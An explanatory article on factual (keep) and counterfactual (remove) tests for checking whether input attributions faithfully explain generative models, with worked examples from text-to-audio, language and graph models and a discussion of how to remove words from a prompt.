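# Factual and counterfactual tests of input attributions for generative models

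## Input attributions, generative models and the two tests

An input attribution is an explanation that gives each part of a prompt an importance value for one output of a generative model. A developer might use it to find out why a model went wrong, and a user might use it to decide which word of a prompt to change. Both uses depend on the values reflecting what the model did with the prompt. Nobody can tell whether they do just by reading them, so researchers alter the prompt and see what happens to the output. The factual test, or keep test, keeps only the parts with high values and measures how well the original output is preserved. The counterfactual test, or remove test, removes those parts and measures how much the output changes.

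Both tests predate current generative models. Researchers designed them for classifiers, which return one label per input, and this causes several of the difficulties in applying them to generated text or sound.

### From a prompt to an output

A generative model learns statistical patterns from a large collection of text, images or sound and then produces new material of the same kind. The user's input is called the prompt. AudioGen, for example, turns a written description into sound. *AudioGenX* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution method for AudioGen and clearly explains the steps by which the model generates sound.

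AudioGen first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens that Kang and colleagues list include "rain" and "thunder" but also "rog" (presumably from "frog") and "ing". A text encoder converts these tokens into vectors (lists of numbers). A decoder then builds the sound step by step out of audio tokens, which are entries in a fixed catalogue of sound codes. At each step, the decoder uses the text vectors and the audio tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next audio token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step until the clip is long enough. Another component converts the finished sequence into audio. Large language models, the models behind chatbots, generate text in much the same way, with text tokens in place of audio tokens.

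The random draw is called sampling. Suppose that at some step the probabilities are 0.7 for a token that starts a bark and 0.3 for one that continues the sound of rain. About three draws in ten will continue the rain, and every later step then builds on a clip with no bark in it yet. Many systems restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens, but Kang and colleagues point out that with k at 250, the draw can still land on the 250th most probable token.

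A number called the seed fixes all the random draws. The same prompt, settings and seed should give the same clip again, while a new seed will usually give a different one. Diffusion models, the other common type of audio generator, start from random noise and refine it over many steps, and the seed fixes the noise.

### What an attribution claims

Suppose a user gives a text-to-audio model the prompt "a dog barks while rain falls" and gets five seconds of barking over rain. An attribution method assigns each word a value between 0 and 1, and "dog" and "barks" get the highest values. Those two words are the marked set, the parts of the prompt that the attribution selects as important. Usually the marked set is the top-scoring tokens, and someone must choose how many to include. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for text classifiers, took as many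 tokens as human annotators had marked on average in the same dataset.

According to the attribution, "dog" and "barks" did more than the other four words to produce this clip. This applies to the clip, not to the prompt in general. Kang and colleagues generated two clips from one prompt that mentioned water and birds, and only the first clip contained birdsong. Their method gave "birds" a value of 0.54 for the first clip and 0.14 for the second, while the value for "water" barely changed, from 0.98 to 0.99.

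There is some reason to doubt the marked set in the dog example. Across the 1,000 captions in their test set, Kang and colleagues found an average value of 0.782 for "rain" (29 occurrences) and 0.129 for "while" (86 occurrences). An attribution that puts "rain" on the same side as "while" would therefore be unusual for AudioGen. It would also be wrong if the rain in the clip came from the word "rain", and a good test should be able to show this.

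The test aims to measure faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take to be the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Marking "dog" and "barks" is quite plausible because most listeners would notice a bark first, but that is a fact about listeners rather than the model.

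A case from *AudioGenX* shows how the two can come apart. The researchers gave AudioGen a prompt with the phrase "without thunder", and the clip contained thunder. Anyone asked to highlight the words that matter in that prompt would highlight "without", because it reverses the meaning. The attribution gave "without" a lower value than "thunder", which looks odd and fits the clip much better. (Kang and colleagues guess that the training data contained too few negations for the model to learn from.)

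DeYoung and colleagues measured the gap on a larger scale. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, they compared two ways of scoring the importance of tokens. One used attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each token contributes to a later computation. The other was LIME, which reruns the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators had highlighted, scoring 0.244 against LIME's 0.208 on a measure that rises when highlighted tokens rank near the top. But removing the tokens that attention ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted label by only 0.036, hardly more than the 0.029 for random tokens. Removing LIME's top tokens lowered it by 0.213. On two other datasets, FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME scored better on both measures, so a plausible attribution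 can also be faithful, but an evaluator has to measure the two separately.

### The two tests on one prompt

In the keep test, the evaluator cuts the prompt down to the marked words, "dog barks", generates a clip and compares it with the original. This tests sufficiency, meaning whether the marked words are enough to produce the output. If the new clip has barking but no rain, the marked set should score lower because part of the original is missing. However, a score that measures only the most prominent sound in the clip may not reflect the missing rain.

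In the remove test, the evaluator deletes the marked set, leaving "a while rain falls", and compares the outputs again. This tests necessity, or whether the output needed those words. If the barking disappears, the words were needed for it. If a dog still barks, either the attribution is flawed or the model tends to add dogs to rainy scenes. The marked set could do well on this test even though it omits "rain", because losing the dog changes the clip a lot.

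"A while rain falls" is also ungrammatical, which makes it an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in the model's training data. Some of the change may therefore come from the model's reaction to the gap in the sentence. Instead of deleting words, Kang and colleagues reduced the influence of each text token inside the model in proportion to its value.

### Where the tests came from

The usual reference for the two tests in language processing is *ERASER*, which calls them sufficiency and comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues credited the ideas to earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Zaidan and colleagues that built "contrast examples" by removing the supporting passages from a document. In the benchmark's example, a model answers "Forest" to a multiple-choice question. Deleting the marked words should make the model less confident in "Forest" (comprehensiveness), and giving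 it only those words should leave its confidence about the same (sufficiency). The researchers presented both measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

A parallel line of work studies graph neural networks, whose input is a network of nodes and edges, such as a molecule with its atoms and bonds. An explanation in this work is a subgraph, a part of the network. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) traces the removal measure to Pope and colleagues (2019) and the keep measure to Yuan and colleagues. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey*, by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), presents the two together as Fidelity+ (remove) and Fidelity− (keep). Later work also cites *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021),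 for fidelity, but that paper used only the removal measure.

The paired terms "factual" and "counterfactual" come from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, in which Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) borrowed them from causal inference. Factual reasoning is about whether B will happen given that A did, and counterfactual reasoning is about whether B would still happen if A had not. Their example is a molecule that a model labels as mutagenic, where chemists know the cause to be a nitrobenzene group. A factual search, for a sufficient subgraph, returned the group plus some superfluous carbon bonds. A counterfactual search, for a necessary subgraph, returned only three bonds. Removing them breaks the group and flips the label, but they are not the whole cause. Tan and colleagues therefore combined the two searches, and Kang and colleagues applied the terms and the combined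 search to audio.

Other surveys added more names. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) uses "inverse fidelity" for the keep test. The table lists the main names.

| Source | Keep the marked set | Remove the marked set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeYoung and colleagues (text) | sufficiency | comprehensiveness |
| Yuan and colleagues, taxonomic survey (graphs) | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
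| Tan and colleagues (graphs) | factual; probability of sufficiency | counterfactual; probability of necessity |
| *An Experimental Survey* (graphs) | inverse fidelity | fidelity |
| Kang and colleagues (audio) | Fid<sub>F</sub>, KL<sub>F</sub> | Fid<sub>CF</sub>, KL<sub>CF</sub> |

Names in the same column refer to the same test, but a high score can be good under one name and bad under another. Sufficiency in ERASER and Fidelity− both measure a drop in probability, so a low score means that the marked part was sufficient. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the percentage of cases in which the marked part alone gives the same prediction, so a high score is good. For the remove test, a high score is good under all these names.

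The word "fidelity" on its own is even more ambiguous. In the 2021 paper by Yuan and colleagues it means the remove test. In the 2023 survey it means how close the prediction from the explanation alone comes to the original one, which is the keep test. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) uses it for Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−. Shanklin and colleagues note that many writers use it as a synonym for faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions and found that researchers across the field use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. A reported fidelity of 0.4 therefore can't be safely interpreted without looking up the formula. Here fidelity always means the drop in the probability of the original output, or of its top label,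 after a change to the prompt.

The term "counterfactual explanation" can also be confusing, because it names an explanation and not a test. A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to an input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had asked for $16,000 less. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapted the idea to prompts. Their algorithm masks the words of a prompt one at a time, then in groups, and returns the smallest sets whose absence pushes some property of the outputs, such as toxicity, below a threshold. Each step of that search looks just like a remove test, but the search produces a set of words, while the remove test starts from a set already marked by an attribution method and returns a score for it.

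### What a generative model changes

A classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, and an evaluator can track the probability of one label. A generative model produces a whole clip or text, so the evaluator has to choose which aspect of it to measure. Kang and colleagues ran each clip through a separate audio classifier and tracked the label probabilities, and Goethals and colleagues also placed a classifier after the generator. The output also varies when the prompt stays the same. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and scored the sentiment of each story. Most were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average rose above zero, but many stories were still negative. Comparing one story from each prompt could therefore have shown sentiment rising,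 falling or staying about the same. Similarly, in the barking dog example, if the clip from "a while rain falls" differs from the original, some of that difference would have appeared with the full prompt and a new seed. The remove test means little until the evaluator knows how much. That amount is the seed floor, the score from rerunning the unaltered prompt with new seeds.

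## Choosing between the keep test and the remove test

Both tests turn a marked set into a number in nearly the same way. Call the full prompt x and the marked set R, and let s be the probability that the model gives to its original output. For a classifier, s is the probability of the label it chose. For a language model, s can be the probability of the text it originally wrote, which the evaluator holds fixed while changing the prompt. The formulas come from DeYoung and colleagues:

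sufficiency = s(x) − s(R only)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good marked set has low sufficiency (the score for the keep test) and high comprehensiveness (the score for the remove test). If the probability is 0.9 with the full prompt, 0.85 with only the marked words and 0.2 with only the unmarked words, then sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.7, so the marked set does well on both.

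Either score can be negative. On the MultiRC dataset, the words that LIME ranked highest had an average sufficiency of −0.079, so the model was more confident in its answer with only those words than with the whole passage.

The two formulas differ only in which part of the prompt the model receives. Removing "dog barks" from "a dog barks while rain falls" leaves "a while rain falls", which is also the prompt for a keep test of the other four words. The comprehensiveness of a marked set therefore always equals the sufficiency of everything outside it. Knowing how well the model does with only the marked words doesn't tell you how well it does without them, or vice versa.

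### When either word is enough, and when the output needs both

If a user asks a music generator for "a cheerful, happy tune" and gets one, either adjective alone would probably have been enough. But if a user asks an image generator for "a cartoon hot dog" and gets a sausage in a bun, the prompt needed both "hot" and "dog" to produce it. The table gives illustrative probabilities for both cases, with an attribution that marks only one word of the pair.

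| | Either word is enough ("cheerful, happy") | The output needs both words ("hot dog") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability with both words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with one word | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither word | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency of one word | 0 (passes) | 0.8 (fails) |
| Comprehensiveness of one word | 0 (fails) | 0.8 (passes) |

If the attribution marks both words of the pair, it passes both tests in both cases, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8. So each failure in the table happens because the marked set leaves out one of the words. A single marked word fails the keep test when it needs the other word, and it fails the remove test when the other word is still in the prompt and can substitute for it.

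A document can also fail the remove test because the model learned the same information in training. If a prompt contains a document saying that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital of France, deleting the document will hardly change the answer, even though the document supports it.

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" can mislead readers who know them from logic, where y is sufficient for x whenever x is necessary for y. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this doesn't hold for causes. For example, the word "hot" was a necessary cause of the cartoon sausage, but the sausage did not cause the word "hot".

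### Why removing one token at a time misleads

Many attribution methods value each token by deleting it alone and measuring how far the probability of the original output falls. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPrompt*, criticised this approach using the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The words that matter most for the story are surely "doctor" and "patient". But the model can infer a doctor from "patient" and a patient from "doctor", so deleting either word alone has little effect and both get low values. Chang and colleagues argue that the top token would be "his". One possible reason is that "his" gives the doctor's gender, which the model can't recover from any other word.

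Suppose the story has a probability of 0.80 with the full prompt, 0.75 without "doctor", 0.75 without "patient" and 0.60 without "his". The words' scores are then 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, so "his" ranks highest. If removing "doctor" and "patient" together lowers the probability to 0.10, their joint effect is 0.70, seven times the sum of their separate effects.

In the hot dog example, deleting one word at a time instead overstates the words' combined effect. Deleting either word lowers the score by 0.8, so the two values add up to 1.6, but deleting both words also lowers it by only 0.8. One-at-a-time values can therefore be far too small or too large, and the values alone are not enough to tell which.

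Chang and colleagues look for the k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original output. Checking every combination is feasible for the doctor prompt, which has nine words and 36 pairs, but a prompt of 200 tokens has more than 1.3 million sets of three. So XPrompt starts with the k tokens that have the largest gradients (a measure of how sharply the probability responds to a small change in each token). It then repeatedly swaps a token in this set for one outside it, accepting the swap if the probability falls further.

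This handles the doctor and the patient, but only if k is at least 2. With k at 1, an exhaustive search would return "his" again. The search maximises the quantity that the remove test measures, so good results on that test are mainly evidence that the search works. The marked sets could still fail the keep test.

### How the tests can rank explanations in opposite orders

The tests can also disagree about which of two explanations is better. Take a prompt with three tokens and these probabilities for the original output:

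| Tokens in the prompt | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 |

One attribution marks token 1 and another marks token 2. For token 1, sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. For token 2, sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Token 1 therefore does better on the keep test (lower sufficiency is better), while token 2 does better on the remove test (higher comprehensiveness is better).

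This happens because tokens 2 and 3 work as a pair, like "hot" and "dog". Each achieves little alone, but together they reach 0.8. Token 1 alone does more than token 2 alone, but the pair can replace it. Removing token 2 breaks the pair and leaves the model with token 1. I don't think we can usefully say which token is "more important" here without knowing how the answer will be used.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal is possible for three published measures at once. The third measure is explanation infidelity, which checks how closely the attribution's values predict the changes in the model's score when someone perturbs the input. Their example has four features, a score of 20 for the full input, and three attributions that each mark two features. (Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities.)

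| Marked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each measure. The perturbations in this example remove one feature at a time, and the score drops by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution in the first row has exactly those values, so its infidelity is zero, but it does worst of the three on both the keep test and the remove test. An attribution can therefore match the effect of removing each feature alone and still be a poor guide to which set of features to choose.

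The proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice. On five of the seven datasets tested by DeYoung and colleagues, the gradient method beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost to it on sufficiency. The differences in sufficiency were only 0.009 to 0.015, though, and could easily be noise. LIME beat both methods on both tests on six of the seven datasets. In these data, the choice of test mattered for close comparisons but mostly didn't matter when one method was much better.

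### Marking everything, and what a combined score hides

Marking the whole prompt trivially passes both tests. Sufficiency is then exactly 0, since keeping everything changes nothing. Comprehensiveness is the difference between the full prompt and an empty one, which is usually the largest drop available. Tan and colleagues made the same point about graphs: the whole graph always gives the same prediction as itself, but it is uninformative as an explanation.

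Adding an extra word to a marked set, such as "a" to "hot dog", will rarely hurt its score on either test. Both tests penalise a set for leaving words out, but neither reliably penalises it for including too many, so a fair comparison needs marked sets of equal size.

Tan and colleagues dealt with this partly by making their method, CF², search for small subgraphs, and partly by combining the two tests. They took the probability of sufficiency (PS), the percentage of graphs that keep their label on the marked subgraph alone, and the probability of necessity (PN), the percentage whose label changes without it. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

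F<sub>NS</sub> = 2 × PN × PS / (PN + PS)

A harmonic mean stays low unless both parts are reasonably high. On the Mutag<sub>0</sub> molecule dataset, CF-GNNExplainer had a PN of 96.26% but a PS of only 7.48%. The ordinary average of the two is about 52%, while their harmonic mean, F<sub>NS</sub>, is 13.88%. The lower score seems right because the method's explanations are rarely sufficient.

The score is less helpful for methods that are closer together. These are the results for two other methods on the same molecules, both of which marked 15 edges:

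| Method | PN | PS | F<sub>NS</sub> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNNExplainer | 71.79% | 97.44% | 82.67% |
| Gem | 83.01% | 76.42% | 79.58% |

GNNExplainer's combined score is three points higher than Gem's. But removing GNNExplainer's subgraph left the label unchanged for 28% of the molecules, against 17% for Gem. Someone who wants to know which bonds to change to make a molecule non-mutagenic should therefore probably prefer Gem, despite its lower combined score.

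F<sub>NS</sub> also does not show whether the same explanations pass both tests. Two methods that each have a PN and a PS of 50% both get an F<sub>NS</sub> of 50%, even if half of one method's explanations pass both tests and the rest pass neither, while each of the other method's explanations passes exactly one. For the molecules, the percentages in the table imply that between 69% and 72% of GNNExplainer's subgraphs passed both tests, and between 59% and 76% of Gem's did. So Gem may have produced more explanations that were both necessary and sufficient, despite its lower combined score.

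*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes earlier approaches as covering either necessity or sufficiency, or a heuristic trade-off between them. It proposes optimising the joint probability that an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. That probability is hard to obtain, partly because adding a piece of the input can lower the model's score as well as raise it, so the method optimises a lower bound instead. A simple evaluation of a classifier can avoid much of this difficulty by running both tests on each explanation and counting how many pass both.

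Another problem is that PN and PS depend only on whether the predicted label changes. If removing the marked set lowers that label's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class problem, PN treats this as no change.

For these reasons I think evaluators should report both scores even if they also report a combined one. Reporting both also helps readers catch mistakes. Tan and colleagues report a PN of 71.64%, a PS of 99.50% and an F<sub>NS</sub> of 72.79% for GNNExplainer on the node features of CiteSeer, a citation network. Their own formula gives an F<sub>NS</sub> of 83.30%, which moves GNNExplainer from last of three methods to second, just behind CF² at 83.60%. Readers can find this only because the table includes PN and PS. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also reports sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately for generated text, across six language models.

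*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) varies the balance between sufficiency and necessity. In its experiments, changing this balance could reveal important features that a search for only sufficient or only necessary ones would miss. The paper also reports that many common attribution methods don't reliably identify either kind.

### Whether one measure is correct

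Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified", so there is no single right measure for researchers to find. An explanation can only be accurate relative to some claim about the model's behaviour, and a list of marked words doesn't specify which claim. It could mean that the output depended on these words or that they were enough to produce it, and each of these claims can be true or false.

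Shanklin and colleagues break each measure into three components to show where measures differ. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator gives to the model, the assessment is the rule for which response counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation is the way of combining the results into one number. The keep test gives the model only the marked words and counts a high score in the explanation's favour, while the remove test gives it the input without those words and counts a low score in favour. Neither test needs aggregation because each has only one comparison. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

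Two evaluators who agree on the claim can still get different results if they choose different comparisons. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures sufficiency by holding one feature fixed, varying all the others, and counting how often the output changes. For a prompt, this would mean keeping "rain" and trying many different words around it, whereas DeYoung and colleagues would delete everything else. "Rain" might count as sufficient under one procedure and not the other.

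Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different quantities, rather than one quantity imperfectly. I find this convincing for the two tests discussed here. If measurement error caused their disagreement, better measurement should remove it, but the three-token example above has no measurement error and the rankings are still opposite. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, are a matter of measurement error.

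Their case study is the adverse action notice. In the US, a lender that rejects a credit application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine learning model makes the decision. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the factors could switch from the reference values to the applicant's. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

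Shanklin and colleagues described this procedure using their components and looked for legal or practical reasons for each choice of comparison. They found good reasons to use a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant, one example method in the official guidance uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and such a reference shows applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, although its published illustration used a much stronger profile, with every variable at its favourable 75th percentile.

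They found no equally clear support for the way the procedure divides joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high credit utilisation add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure gives credit history and utilisation 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

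As in the hot dog case, one possible approach is to rank factors by their individual effects. That ranking gives neither factor any credit if the penalty applies when either is present, because correcting just one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open.

Of these sources, Tan and colleagues provide the best evidence for a single correct measure. On three datasets with known correct explanations, they ranked four methods by F<sub>NS</sub> and by agreement with those explanations. The two rankings were identical on all three datasets, which is unlikely to be luck even with only four methods.

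However, they measured agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the marked subgraph is correct) and recall (how much of the correct subgraph is marked). Using F1 assumes that including too much and leaving things out are about equally bad. On Mutag<sub>0</sub>, CF-GNNExplainer had the highest precision of the four methods, at 66.09%, but the lowest F<sub>NS</sub>. A chemist who cared only about precision would have ranked it first. The result shows that F<sub>NS</sub> is a good stand-in for F1 when the correct explanation is unknown, but not that F1 is the right measure for everyone.

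I think Shanklin and colleagues are right that sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things, and that refining them won't turn them into a single measure. Some measures are still better than others, because once an evaluator has decided what the marked set is supposed to show, only some tests check for it. Their analysis covers only models that make predictions. With a generative model, the evaluator must also choose which aspect of the output the score should track.

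### Which purposes call for which test

For debugging, the remove test is usually the better place to start. A developer who finds thunder in a clip that should have none wants to know which word to take out of the prompt, and the remove test shows what happens without it. If the thunder persists, there is another cause, either elsewhere in the prompt or in the model. The keep test is useful for finding a short prompt that reproduces the fault, but passing it doesn't mean that deleting the marked words will fix the fault.

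An audit needs both tests, scored separately. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants who have a low income or belong to a protected group, and the lender gives low income as the only reason. The keep test passes, because low income alone leads to rejection. The remove test fails for a low-income member of the group, because raising that person's income doesn't change the decision. Now suppose the model rejects only applicants who have a low income and belong to the group. The remove test passes, because raising the income leads to approval, but the keep test fails, because low income alone doesn't lead to rejection. An auditor who ran only one test could miss one of these two forms of discrimination, and averaging over many applicants could obscure both.

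People who act on an explanation also need it to contain no false positives. In an example from Subhash and colleagues, a loan applicant receives a list of things to change, and each item should make a difference. Neither test reliably detects extra items, so an evaluator should also change each item alone. (Removing one item at a time misled the attribution for the doctor story, but it is suitable here because the applicant may well change only one thing.) A scientist using a model of protein interactions may care more about avoiding omissions, since irrelevant features are easy enough to discard with some expertise, whereas a missing feature could be a missed discovery. This again calls for both tests, because each detects a different kind of omission.

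The remove test suits someone who wants to get rid of a feature of the output by deleting words from the prompt. For someone who wants a shorter prompt with the same output, the keep test is better, because the marked set is the shortened prompt. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts this way to save on the cost of input tokens. It ranks the tokens with a separate, smaller model and assumes that the ranking reflects how much each deletion would harm the performance of the large model that receives the prompt. When that assumption fails, the method discards tokens that are important to the large model's output. The paper advises against using it on prompts whose correctness or safety depends on every constraint staying in place.

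## Removing part of a prompt without breaking the input

Both tests run the model on a prompt with words missing, but language models have no standard way of representing a missing word. The evaluator must either join the remaining text or replace the missing words with something else. These options give the model different inputs, so the choice can determine whether an attribution passes.

### Six ways to take words out

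Suppose an attribution marks "dog barks" in "a dog barks while rain falls", and the evaluator runs the remove test.

| Method | What the model receives | What the test then measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | "a while rain falls" | Loss of the words, plus the effect of a broken sentence |
| Mask symbols | "a ___ ___ while rain falls" | Loss of the words, plus the model's reaction to the symbols |
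| Random words | "a table seven while rain falls" | Loss of the words, plus the effect of unrelated ones |
| Zeroed attention | All six words, but the model can't draw on "dog" or "barks" | Loss of two words' influence inside the model |
| Scaled cross-attention | All six words, with less weight on "dog" and "barks" | A partial loss of that influence |
| Rewriting by a second model | "a cat purrs while rain falls" | The effect of swapping the words for plausible alternatives |

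Deleting words matches what a user would do to the prompt, but it shifts every later word to an earlier position. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, many implementations therefore substitute a baseline token to keep the length the same.

Replacements for the removed text vary widely. Goethals and colleagues use underscores, which, unlike deletion, show that something in the prompt is hidden. *DMDIntel* (2026), an attribution method for language models, replaces the top tokens with whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text.

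The two attention methods change the model's computation and leave the text intact. In an attention step, the model averages the token vectors using weights that add up to 1. Suppose "dog" has a weight of 0.4, "barks" has 0.3 and the other words have 0.3 combined. Zeroed attention usually blocks "dog" before the model normalises the weights, so "barks" rises to 0.5 and the other words to 0.5 combined. Kang and colleagues instead multiply the weights after normalisation, in the cross-attention layers where AudioGen uses the prompt. Multiplying the weight for "dog" by 0 leaves the other weights unchanged, so they add up to only 0.6 and the decoder receives a weaker text signal overall.

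Kang and colleagues use each token's attribution value as the multiplier in the keep test and 1 minus that value in the remove test, so an attribution with high values everywhere keeps more of the prompt. If one attribution gives "dog" 0.9, "barks" 0.8 and the other four words 0.1 each, the values add up to 2.1. If another gives "dog" and "barks" 0.95 each and the others 0.6 each, they add up to 4.3. The second will probably do better on the keep test even if the first describes the model more accurately. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies the same problem in tests where a token's value sets its probability of staying in the prompt. It transforms the values so that every attribution method retains the same expected amount of information.

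*Noiser* (2025) avoids leaving gaps in the input by adding a small, bounded amount of noise to the token vectors. This measures how sensitive the output is to small disturbances, not how it changes when a word is absent.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Removing words can make a prompt unnatural, as with "a while rain falls", and this alone can lower the probability of the original output, even if the model was not using those words. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) call this the main drawback of the common tests, because evaluators usually attribute the drop to the deleted words when the unnatural input might be the main cause.

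For example, suppose the original output has a probability of 0.9 with the full prompt, 0.3 with "a while rain falls" and 0.5 with "rain falls". Neither shortened prompt mentions a dog, so 0.2 of the 0.6 drop with "a while rain falls" comes from the leftover words "a while". The remove test therefore overstates the importance of "dog barks" by 0.2. In the keep test, the same effect makes a marked set look less sufficient than it is.

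*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, warns that altering an input can make a model refuse to answer, especially when the text becomes less natural. A refusal has almost nothing in common with the original answer, so the remove test would record a large effect whichever words the evaluator removed.

How unusual an input is for a model depends on its training. Masked language models such as BERT learn by filling in gaps, so mask symbols are normal input for them. Autoregressive models, which include most current chatbots, learn by predicting the next token and may rarely or never have seen a mask symbol. Evaluators took several of these methods from work on masked models and applied them to autoregressive ones.

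Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raised the related objection that explanations relying on out-of-distribution inputs are "socially misaligned". In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's summary, people expect an attribution to show which features drove the decision, but on such inputs the scores reflect the model's priors instead of the features it learned to use.

### Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, had a second language model, the editor, rewrite the marked words to keep the altered input natural. They trained the editor on ordinary labelled texts to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. For each text, they hid 5% to 50% of the tokens at random, added the label (such as "positive"), and had the editor reproduce the full text.

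The test then has four steps:

1. The model under test classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the chosen label over the runner-up.
2. The evaluator masks the top 10% of tokens and gives the editor the masked text with the runner-up label.
3. The editor fills the gaps, and the model classifies the new text.
4. If the label hasn't flipped, the evaluator masks another 10% and tries again, stopping at 50%.

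The best attribution method flips the label with the least masking. In "a gorgeous film", a good method would mark "gorgeous", which the editor might replace with "tedious".

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used three editors (Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B) and two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned one version on each classification task and used the other, which was instruction-tuned, as released. The texts came from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews) and AG-News (news stories in four topics).

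They also measured how odd the altered texts were. For each version of Gemma-2b, they computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts, which is higher when a model finds a text more surprising. An altered text counted as out of distribution if it was more surprising than 99% of the originals. About 1% of unaltered texts would fail this check, so a score near 1% is as good as possible. These are the percentages for SST-2, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 50%:

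| Replacement for the marked tokens | Instruction-tuned, gradient norm | Instruction-tuned, KernelSHAP | Fine-tuned, KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| Unknown token | 97.5% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Zeroed attention | 80.9% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
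| GPT-J-6B editor | 8.3% | 6.4% | 0.9% |

Two attribution methods, gradient norm and KernelSHAP, selected the tokens. Gradient norm ranks tokens by the size of their gradients, while KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a simple model to the results of many altered inputs.

For the instruction-tuned model, the four standard replacements mostly produced text far outside its normal range, while the editors' texts looked nearly ordinary. Deleting the tokens KernelSHAP chose produced odd text four times as often as deleting the tokens gradient norm chose (see the deletion row), so a remove test that uses deletion partly compares how badly each method's choices damage the sentence.

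The fine-tuned model was barely affected. On SST-2, no replacement exceeded 3.4% for any attribution method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to corrupted input, but they also cite research showing that it erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect such input. The low percentages could therefore partly mean that the fine-tuned model had become poor at detecting odd text.

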